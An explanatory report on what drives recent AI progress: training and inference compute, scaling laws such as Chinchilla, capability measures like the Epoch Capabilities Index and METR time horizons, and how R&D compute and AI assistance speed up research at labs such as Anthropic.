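# How computing power, simulated environments and international research have driven recent AI progress

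## The inputs to AI progress and how gains are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable within a few years, and researchers have measured the change best in language models. These programs predict what comes next in a text, and with further training they can answer questions, write software and operate a computer. Three inputs to this progress grew over the same period: the computing power that developers use to build and test models, the simulated environments in which models practise, and the research that people in many countries produce and share. Estimating each input's contribution requires knowing where it enters a model's development and what counts as a gain.

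### From pretraining to use

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, describes the stages of training. Developers first gather and filter text from across the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

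Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Developers then refine it in post-training. They may show it worked examples of good answers, and they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes successful behaviour more likely. The grader can be a second model that imitates human preferences, or a program that checks a sum or runs tests on code. Because reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts rather than existing text, as pretraining does, a model that never succeeds at a task has little to learn from it. Reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

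The last stage is use, which engineers call inference. The model's weights normally stay fixed, but the amount of computation can vary. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps often produce a better answer but cost more to run. Bengio and colleagues judge that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference, although larger pretraining runs still help.

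### Computing power and its three uses

Computing power, or compute, is easiest to count in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed instead. The numbers are large enough to need exponents. For example, 10²⁴ FLOP is a million billion billion operations. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, across pretraining and reinforcement learning.

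A developer divides its chips among final training runs, experiments and serving users. The final training run produces the model that people will use. Experiments include small trials of new methods, failed runs and tests of half-finished models. The final run and the experiments together make up R&D compute. A figure for training compute covers only the final run, so two models with identical training compute may have very different amounts of experimental work behind them. During reinforcement learning, a model generates text much as it would for a customer, but those operations count as training because their results change the weights.

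### What each input could contribute

More compute can speed progress by allowing larger training runs and more experiments. Larger runs improve models in a fairly regular way, which researchers describe with scaling laws. Researchers use experiments to find out which methods work.

Simulated environments let AI models practice and get feedback. For a language model, the environment might be a sealed-off computer containing a faulty program, with a set of tests as the grader. For a robot, it might be a physics simulator, where falls cause no damage. Either way, the model can make thousands of attempts that would be slow, costly or dangerous in the real world. The quality of the grader limits how useful this practice is, and graders are hard to build where success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

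Research in many countries supplies methods and people. A laboratory that reads about a successful technique doesn't have to repeat the experiments that led to it, and researchers who move bring knowledge that isn't in any paper. Developers sometimes also transfer capabilities through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" that may come from another company or continent. Bengio and colleagues' examples of language models include Apertus from Switzerland, Mistral from France, EXAONE from South Korea, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi from China.

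### Loss

Loss, the oldest of the three common measures, is the average error of a model's predictions over a large sample of text it has not seen. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 50%, the error is 0.69; if it was 1%, the error is 4.6. Lower loss is better.

Loss is easy to measure, and it changes smoothly even among models too small to do anything useful, so researchers can compare methods without training a full-sized model. It has two serious weaknesses. A drop of 0.1 doesn't show which tasks the model can now do, and loss tracks only the goal of pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks, so a model may get much better at programming while its predictions of ordinary text stay the same or get worse. Judging recent models by loss alone would therefore miss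 much of the improvement that developers have lately been spending money on.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks test what a model can do, using fixed sets of problems with known answers. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time, because it can't distinguish between models that all score near 0% or all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

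Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by stitching many benchmarks together. They borrowed from educational testing, where statisticians compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number for capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, for how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score is

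score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, a computer can search for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores at once. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI builds the continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from 41 benchmarks.

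The ECI scale is a matter of convention. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The effect of a ten-point gain on a benchmark score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score rose by about 14 points per year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

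*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ to explain a problem with the spacing of its scale. The spacing comes from the assumed S-shaped curve, so the step from 130 to 150 may not be the same amount of improvement as the step from 150 to 170. This is a more serious problem than the scale's arbitrary zero, which thermometers also have. The ranking of models is fairly reliable, but claims that progress has doubled in speed depend on the assumed curve.

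A single number also hides differences in skill. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. A high score does not guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch AI's own office to six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

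### Time horizon

Hours are easier to grasp than index points. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this "time horizon" with 170 tasks and 13 models; METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks. Staff time human professionals on each task, usually about four of them, and average the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks they had no usable timings and relied on an expert's value. Then they run the model on every task several times and fit a curve for its probability of success, *p*, against the human time, *t*:

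log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, which equals 2 to the power α/β. For GPT-4 it is about four minutes.

A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works, which is usually several times less. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most paid work is messier, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks.

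A task's difficulty for AI systems does not rise evenly with the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI systems and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

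Long time horizons are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

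METR revised its tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

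The index and the time horizon broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This agreement supports the ranking of models, but it is weaker evidence of how well they do real work, because both measures largely use tasks that a computer can mark.

### Software efficiency and effective compute

Once capability can be measured, researchers can compare how much compute different models need to reach the same level. Suppose an older model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a newer one matches it with 10²⁴ FLOP. The newer model needed a third of the compute, so software efficiency has tripled. "Software" here covers better data as well as better algorithms.

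Effective compute combines the two kinds of gain. Epoch AI defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If the developer now spends the full 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new methods, the result should equal what the old methods would have produced with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the effective compute. The factor of three depends on what "matches" means, because two models with the same loss can score very differently on a programming benchmark. It also depends on which operations the analyst counts, and there is little public data on post-training compute.

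### Why credit has no unique division

It is hard to say what share of a gain each input caused, because the inputs multiply each other. In a hypothetical case where training compute grows tenfold and software efficiency threefold, effective compute rises from 1 unit to 30, a gain of 29. Without the extra compute, the developer would have had 3 units, so compute was responsible for 27 of the 29. Without the better methods, the developer would have had 10 units, so methods were responsible for 20. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 47, which is more than the total gain.

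One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages what an input adds over every order in which the inputs could have arrived. Compute adds 9 units if it comes first and 27 if it comes second, for an average of 18. Methods add 2 or 20, for an average of 11. The averages sum to the total gain of 29, and compute gets 62% of the credit. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) both use Shapley values because their statistical models are nonlinear, so the fitted coefficients cannot be read directly as shares. The Shapley value is a fair way to divide credit, but using it is still a choice. If the same gains are measured in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, compute gets 68%. Since no capability scale has a natural unit, the facts alone do not settle which figure is right.

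Logarithms no longer help when a method's value depends on scale. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Epoch AI summarises, the Transformer's efficiency gain was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The increase from 6.3 to 26 required both the invention and the bigger runs, so one could credit it to either. Historical data do little to separate the two, because compute budgets and methods advanced together.

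Anyone estimating how much an input contributed to AI progress has to specify what stays at its old level in the counterfactual and what may adjust in response. Holding back compute only for final training runs gives a smaller effect than also holding it back for experiments, since researchers running fewer experiments would presumably have found fewer methods. If developers had built no environments for reinforcement learning, they would probably have spent some of that compute on pretraining. If a laboratory abroad had kept a technique secret, someone else might have found it a year later, in which case sharing it made it available about a year sooner.

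## How more training compute makes models more capable

Extra training compute makes a language model more capable in two steps. First, developers can train a larger model on more text, and both changes lower the model's loss. Second, a model with lower loss succeeds at more tasks. Researchers have a short formula for the first step but a much rougher account of the second.

### What the compute pays for

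Researchers also call a model's weights its parameters, and they measure its size by the number of them, *N*. They measure the training text by its number of tokens, *D*. To predict one token, a computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. Training therefore costs about six operations per parameter per token:

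C ≈ 6ND,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP. A developer with twice the compute can double the parameters, double the tokens, or raise both by about 40%.

More parameters let a model store more of the patterns in language, including rare ones, and more training tokens give it more evidence of what those patterns are. Increasing only one helps less and less, because a large model can't learn much from a small amount of text and a small model can't store everything in a large dataset. Developers therefore have to divide a given amount of compute between the two, and researchers changed their view of the best split in 2022.

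### The 2020 scaling laws and the Chinchilla correction

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along power laws, so multiplying an input such as parameters or compute by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95 when data was plentiful. When compute (C) was allocated optimally, loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. Scale affected loss far more than shape did. A model could be much wider and shallower than another of similar size and end within a few percent of its loss.

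Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most new compute on larger models. They found that the best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73, where C is training compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. Developers took this approach for the next two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

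In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revisited the question with more than 400 training runs. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For each budget, the loss plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest used up the budget before training on enough text. The lowest point shifted with the budget in a way that implied model size and training data should grow equally, so ten times the compute should be used to train a model with about 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the tokens. They also compared their recommended model size with the one derived from the 2020 law, using 10²¹ FLOP for each. A model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to their recommendation, ended with a lower loss than one of 4.74 billion,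 close to the size derived from the 2020 law.

Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for adjusting the weights in every run, with large changes early and small ones near the end. When they measured the loss partway through, the model had not yet received its small final adjustments, so it looked worse than a model whose run had been planned for that amount of text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a second cause. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. The difference matters little for large models, but many of the models in the 2020 experiments were small.

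Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and used about as much training compute, but it beat Gopher on most tests. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb.

### The loss formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one equation for the loss, *L*:

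L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. No amount of compute removes this loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, while the exponents α and β set how quickly the terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted all five constants to their results and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

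For Chinchilla, the penalty is 0.08 for limited size and 0.16 for limited data. Adding these to 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly, multiplies both *N* and *D* by 3.16. The penalties shrink to 0.06 and 0.12, and the loss falls to about 1.86. The table continues the calculation and adds a column for the constants that Epoch AI researchers later estimated from the same experiments.

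| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it, and the loss falls by less each time. With the published constants, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.07, and lowering it by the same amount again would take a further 35-fold increase. Each tenfold increase removes the same share, about 29%, of the loss remaining above *E*, so halving that excess takes about a hundred times the compute. Steady progress from scale alone therefore requires compute to keep multiplying.

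Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did the re-fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their best fit was E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Two mistakes in the original paper explain the difference. It rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at typical dataset sizes, and its fitting program stopped before reaching the best fit.

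The correction also resolves a mismatch between the published constants and Chinchilla's design. At the best division of compute, 1% more parameters should lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. With the published constants, these quantities are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text, at about 70 tokens per parameter. With the re-fitted constants, both are about 0.028, which is consistent with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues chose. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also derives that the best ratio hardly changes as compute grows, because the re-fitted exponents are nearly equal.

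The general pattern is much more certain than the second decimal place of the predicted losses. The re-fitted value of *E* alone has a standard error of 0.03, more than half the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The last rows of the table also lie far beyond the original experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than a power law implies. The constants depend on the text, how it is split into tokens, and the training method, and some improvements in method help more at larger scale. Loss can also fall for reasons other than compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made OpenAI's loss curve public. The curve has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

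Developers often deliberately depart from 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above the ratio as deliberately overtrained so that they are cheap to use. On the re-fitted constants, a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size with four times its training tokens would have a loss of 1.99 instead of 1.97, for the same training compute and about a quarter of the cost per token in use. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) shows that, when the two exponents are equal, models overtrained by a fixed factor still improve with compute at the same exponent, though their loss is somewhat higher for the same compute.

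### From lower loss to solved tasks

A small fall in loss, such as from 1.94 to 1.86, can accompany a large gain in capability, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens have little to do with whether a model solves a problem. Long tasks also magnify small improvements, because one wrong step can spoil the result. Suppose a solution depends on 50 decisive tokens and the model gives each correct one a probability of 95%. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the probability rises to 99%, the loss on those tokens falls by only 0.04, but the chance of a complete solution rises to about 61%. In real tasks, a model can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, but the example shows how a task can go from rarely solved to usually solved while loss declines smoothly.

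A comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla suggests how much a small difference in loss can affect a model's abilities. The published formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. The comparison is imperfect because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the program that adjusts the weights, the tokenizer and the mixture of training text, but the two models had the same basic design and similar compute.

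The gains varied widely between tests. Chinchilla scored 82.3% on a set of high-school reading questions, compared with Gopher's 71.6%, but on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored only 80.8% to Gopher's 79.2%. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its unprompted writing contained about as much toxic language as Gopher's. Lower loss thus predicted a better average score, but not which skills would improve or by how much.

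Benchmark scores have also been hard to forecast. In 2021, a group of 73 experienced forecasters predicted the best MMLU score for later years, and their average forecast for June 2023 was 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that figure in March 2022. This miss doesn't show that exam scores are unpredictable from a model's loss, because the forecasters also had to guess how much compute developers would use and how well they would use it.

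Developers nevertheless rely on loss to judge a model early. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) finds it striking how well OpenAI's loss figures still track the performance users perceive, although he gives no numerical test of this.

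The relationship between loss and performance also changes over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models (those whose weights anyone can download) from different dates but with the same pretraining loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the improvement among these models therefore came without any fall in loss, apparently mainly through better post-training. A curve fitted to last year's models would underestimate what a new model with the same loss can do. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

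### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. Compute for the five largest models at any given time has grown about 10,000-fold over the same period. Based on the published Chinchilla constants, one year of fivefold growth removes about a fifth of the loss above *E*, the irreducible loss, even if methods don't improve.

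This growth has come from using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying faster ones. Epoch AI estimates that, for models since 2018, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which allows the shares to add up, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Total compute grew about 4.2-fold a year in that dataset, which starts earlier and covers ten leading models at a time instead of five. Among the top five, more chips account for a larger share, 48%. Developers may also have kept their chips busier, but Epoch AI has utilisation figures for only 22 models and left this factor out.

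Most of the increase in training compute has come from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in a training run has grown fivefold a year while the cost has grown 3.5-fold, so cheaper computation contributed a factor of only about 1.4. Spending can grow quickly for a while, but the length of training runs is closer to its limit. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier developers would reach that length around 2027 on current trends.

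The growth figures are less certain than their precision suggests, because developers rarely disclose training compute. Analysts infer it from chip counts, training times and sometimes a model's performance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that for 2022–2024 alone, the 90% interval on Epoch AI's growth estimate ran from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year, and that most estimates for the largest recent runs are informal. The trend over many years is better supported, because a twofold error in one model's estimate matters little when compute has grown 10,000-fold.

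The largest runs also don't always produce the best models. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 850 times Chinchilla's compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, many of them far less. He said outsiders tend to overestimate the figure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that some of these models advanced the frontier. Developers can evidently reach the frontier with less than a fifth of the compute of the largest known run, so growth in the largest runs may overstate how much of recent progress came from training compute.

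### Compute at the time of use

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer on each task. The model may make one long attempt, planning, checking its work and correcting mistakes, or it may make several separate attempts. If one attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. A person or program must still identify the successful attempt, which is easy for code that has to pass a test but hard for medical advice.

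A model is trained once, but it uses more compute every time it performs a task. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model of Chinchilla's size would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to generate 50 million tokens, or roughly 1/84,000 of its training compute, not counting the extra computation for long contexts. Generating that many tokens for one important problem therefore takes little compute compared with training a larger model, but doing so for millions of users does not.

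In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on short cybersecurity tasks with different token limits and estimated each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate, instead of METR's 50%. Giving the best models 20 times the compute, by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened this horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed a longer exercise, an attack on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

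Extra tokens help because longer tasks require more of them. Across AISI's cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks, when a task took a person twice as long, the minimum number of tokens any model needed to complete it was about 1.6 to 2 times as high. A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so an evaluator may conclude that a model can't do a task when it only ran out of tokens.

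Newer models also make better use of a large token budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Training and computation at the time of use therefore reinforce each other, and some of the apparent speed of progress depends on how many tokens the tester allows. The benefit also varies by subject. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software benchmarks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations where a model can do little to check its own answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

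## How compute for experiments speeds up research

Hoffmann and colleagues ran training experiments to find a rule for getting a better model from the same training compute, and used the results to design Chinchilla. Developers now use a large part of their chips for experiments, so the supply of compute affects how fast they find better methods as well as how large a model they can train.

### What an experiment takes

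A researcher with an idea for improving training, such as a new way to filter the text, usually has to test it to find out whether it works. She writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares their losses. If the change helps, she repeats the comparison with larger models, because some improvements shrink or disappear as models grow. Many ideas fail these tests. The experiments need both her time and the laboratory's chips, and a shortage of either slows the research.

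AI assistance has recently cut the time it takes to prepare an experiment. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Experiments that are quick to set up may still have to wait for chips.

### How developers divide their chips

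AI companies must divide their chips among experiments, final training runs and serving customers. Epoch AI has estimated that about $5 billion of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 went to R&D, and that less than half of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of its released models.

Total compute has grown several-fold since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about four times as many as a year earlier, and that Anthropic had at least a million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

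Final training runs of released models can account for only a small part of Anthropic's computing bill. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 per hour. Experiments, unreleased models and serving customers must account for most of the rest of the bill.

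In September 2026, Anthropic made compute allocation one of three measurements that it reports to the public. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers the share of AI research that AI performs and the oversight of AI agents. Allocation shows where a developer is putting its effort, and compute is among the easiest research inputs for outsiders to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

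### A simple model of labour and compute

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a one-line model of how researchers and chips combine:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Labour includes research work by AI systems as well as by people. Doubling labour alone multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.55, or 1.46. Doubling R&D compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling both doubles the pace. Large increases in only one input bring much less than proportional gains. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives only 3.5 times the pace. To double the pace by increasing only one input, a laboratory would need 3.5 times the labour or 4.7 times the compute.

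The formula doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find. Over several years, a laboratory may need ever more labour and compute to keep the same pace. Steady growth in R&D compute can therefore produce steady progress, and progress accelerates only if inputs grow faster than they used to.

The exponents are rough estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who also uses them, says only that R&D speed "could be roughly" of this form. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and compute equal weight. Budgets offer a check on the exponents, because in a formula of this type a company that spends efficiently will spend on each input in proportion to its exponent. If a laboratory spends more on R&D compute than on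 research staff, the labour exponent should be below 0.5. Doubling labour raises the pace by a factor of 1.32 with an exponent of 0.4, and by 1.62 with an exponent of 0.7.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

The formula also assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other. By this formula, a laboratory that lost half its R&D compute could keep its pace with about 1.76 times the labour. That is plausible if researchers with fewer chips can design experiments that need less compute or discard weak ideas earlier. But if answering an important question requires training large models, more researchers won't help much.

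Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated how far the two inputs can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The inputs were substitutes in one version of their model but complements in another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. When inputs are complements, a shortage of one sharply limits the value of the other. The data fit both versions, so the formula's middle position is an assumption made for convenience.

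If research labor and compute can easily replace each other, AI systems that do research could speed up progress enormously on a fixed stock of chips. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts. Some expect several years of progress to fit into one, while others expect limited compute or scarce ideas to prevent this.

### AI as research labour

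AI systems already do a good deal of research work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading is a stronger claim than helping, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't show how much faster the research goes overall.

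Kwa tried to estimate the speed-up from code output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, labour would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. With Greenblatt's exponents, that would make R&D 1.77 times as fast. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. When Kwa allowed for AI code being wordier and for AI helping less with the most important code, his labour factor fell to between 1.84 and 2.08, which implies R&D about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

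A controlled trial gives cleaner evidence about a narrower question. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used a randomly assigned AI model and had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot used only one task. It also compared the newer model with an older one, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

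Researchers' own impressions of how much AI speeds them up are much less reliable. In an earlier METR trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff, who had more experience with AI than those developers, said in informal polls in October 2026 that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. If that were true of all their research work, the formula would predict that research would go nearly four times as fast even with no additional compute.

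### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's overall pace of research. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied records of training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also provided pretraining and reinforcement-learning metrics and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's account in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

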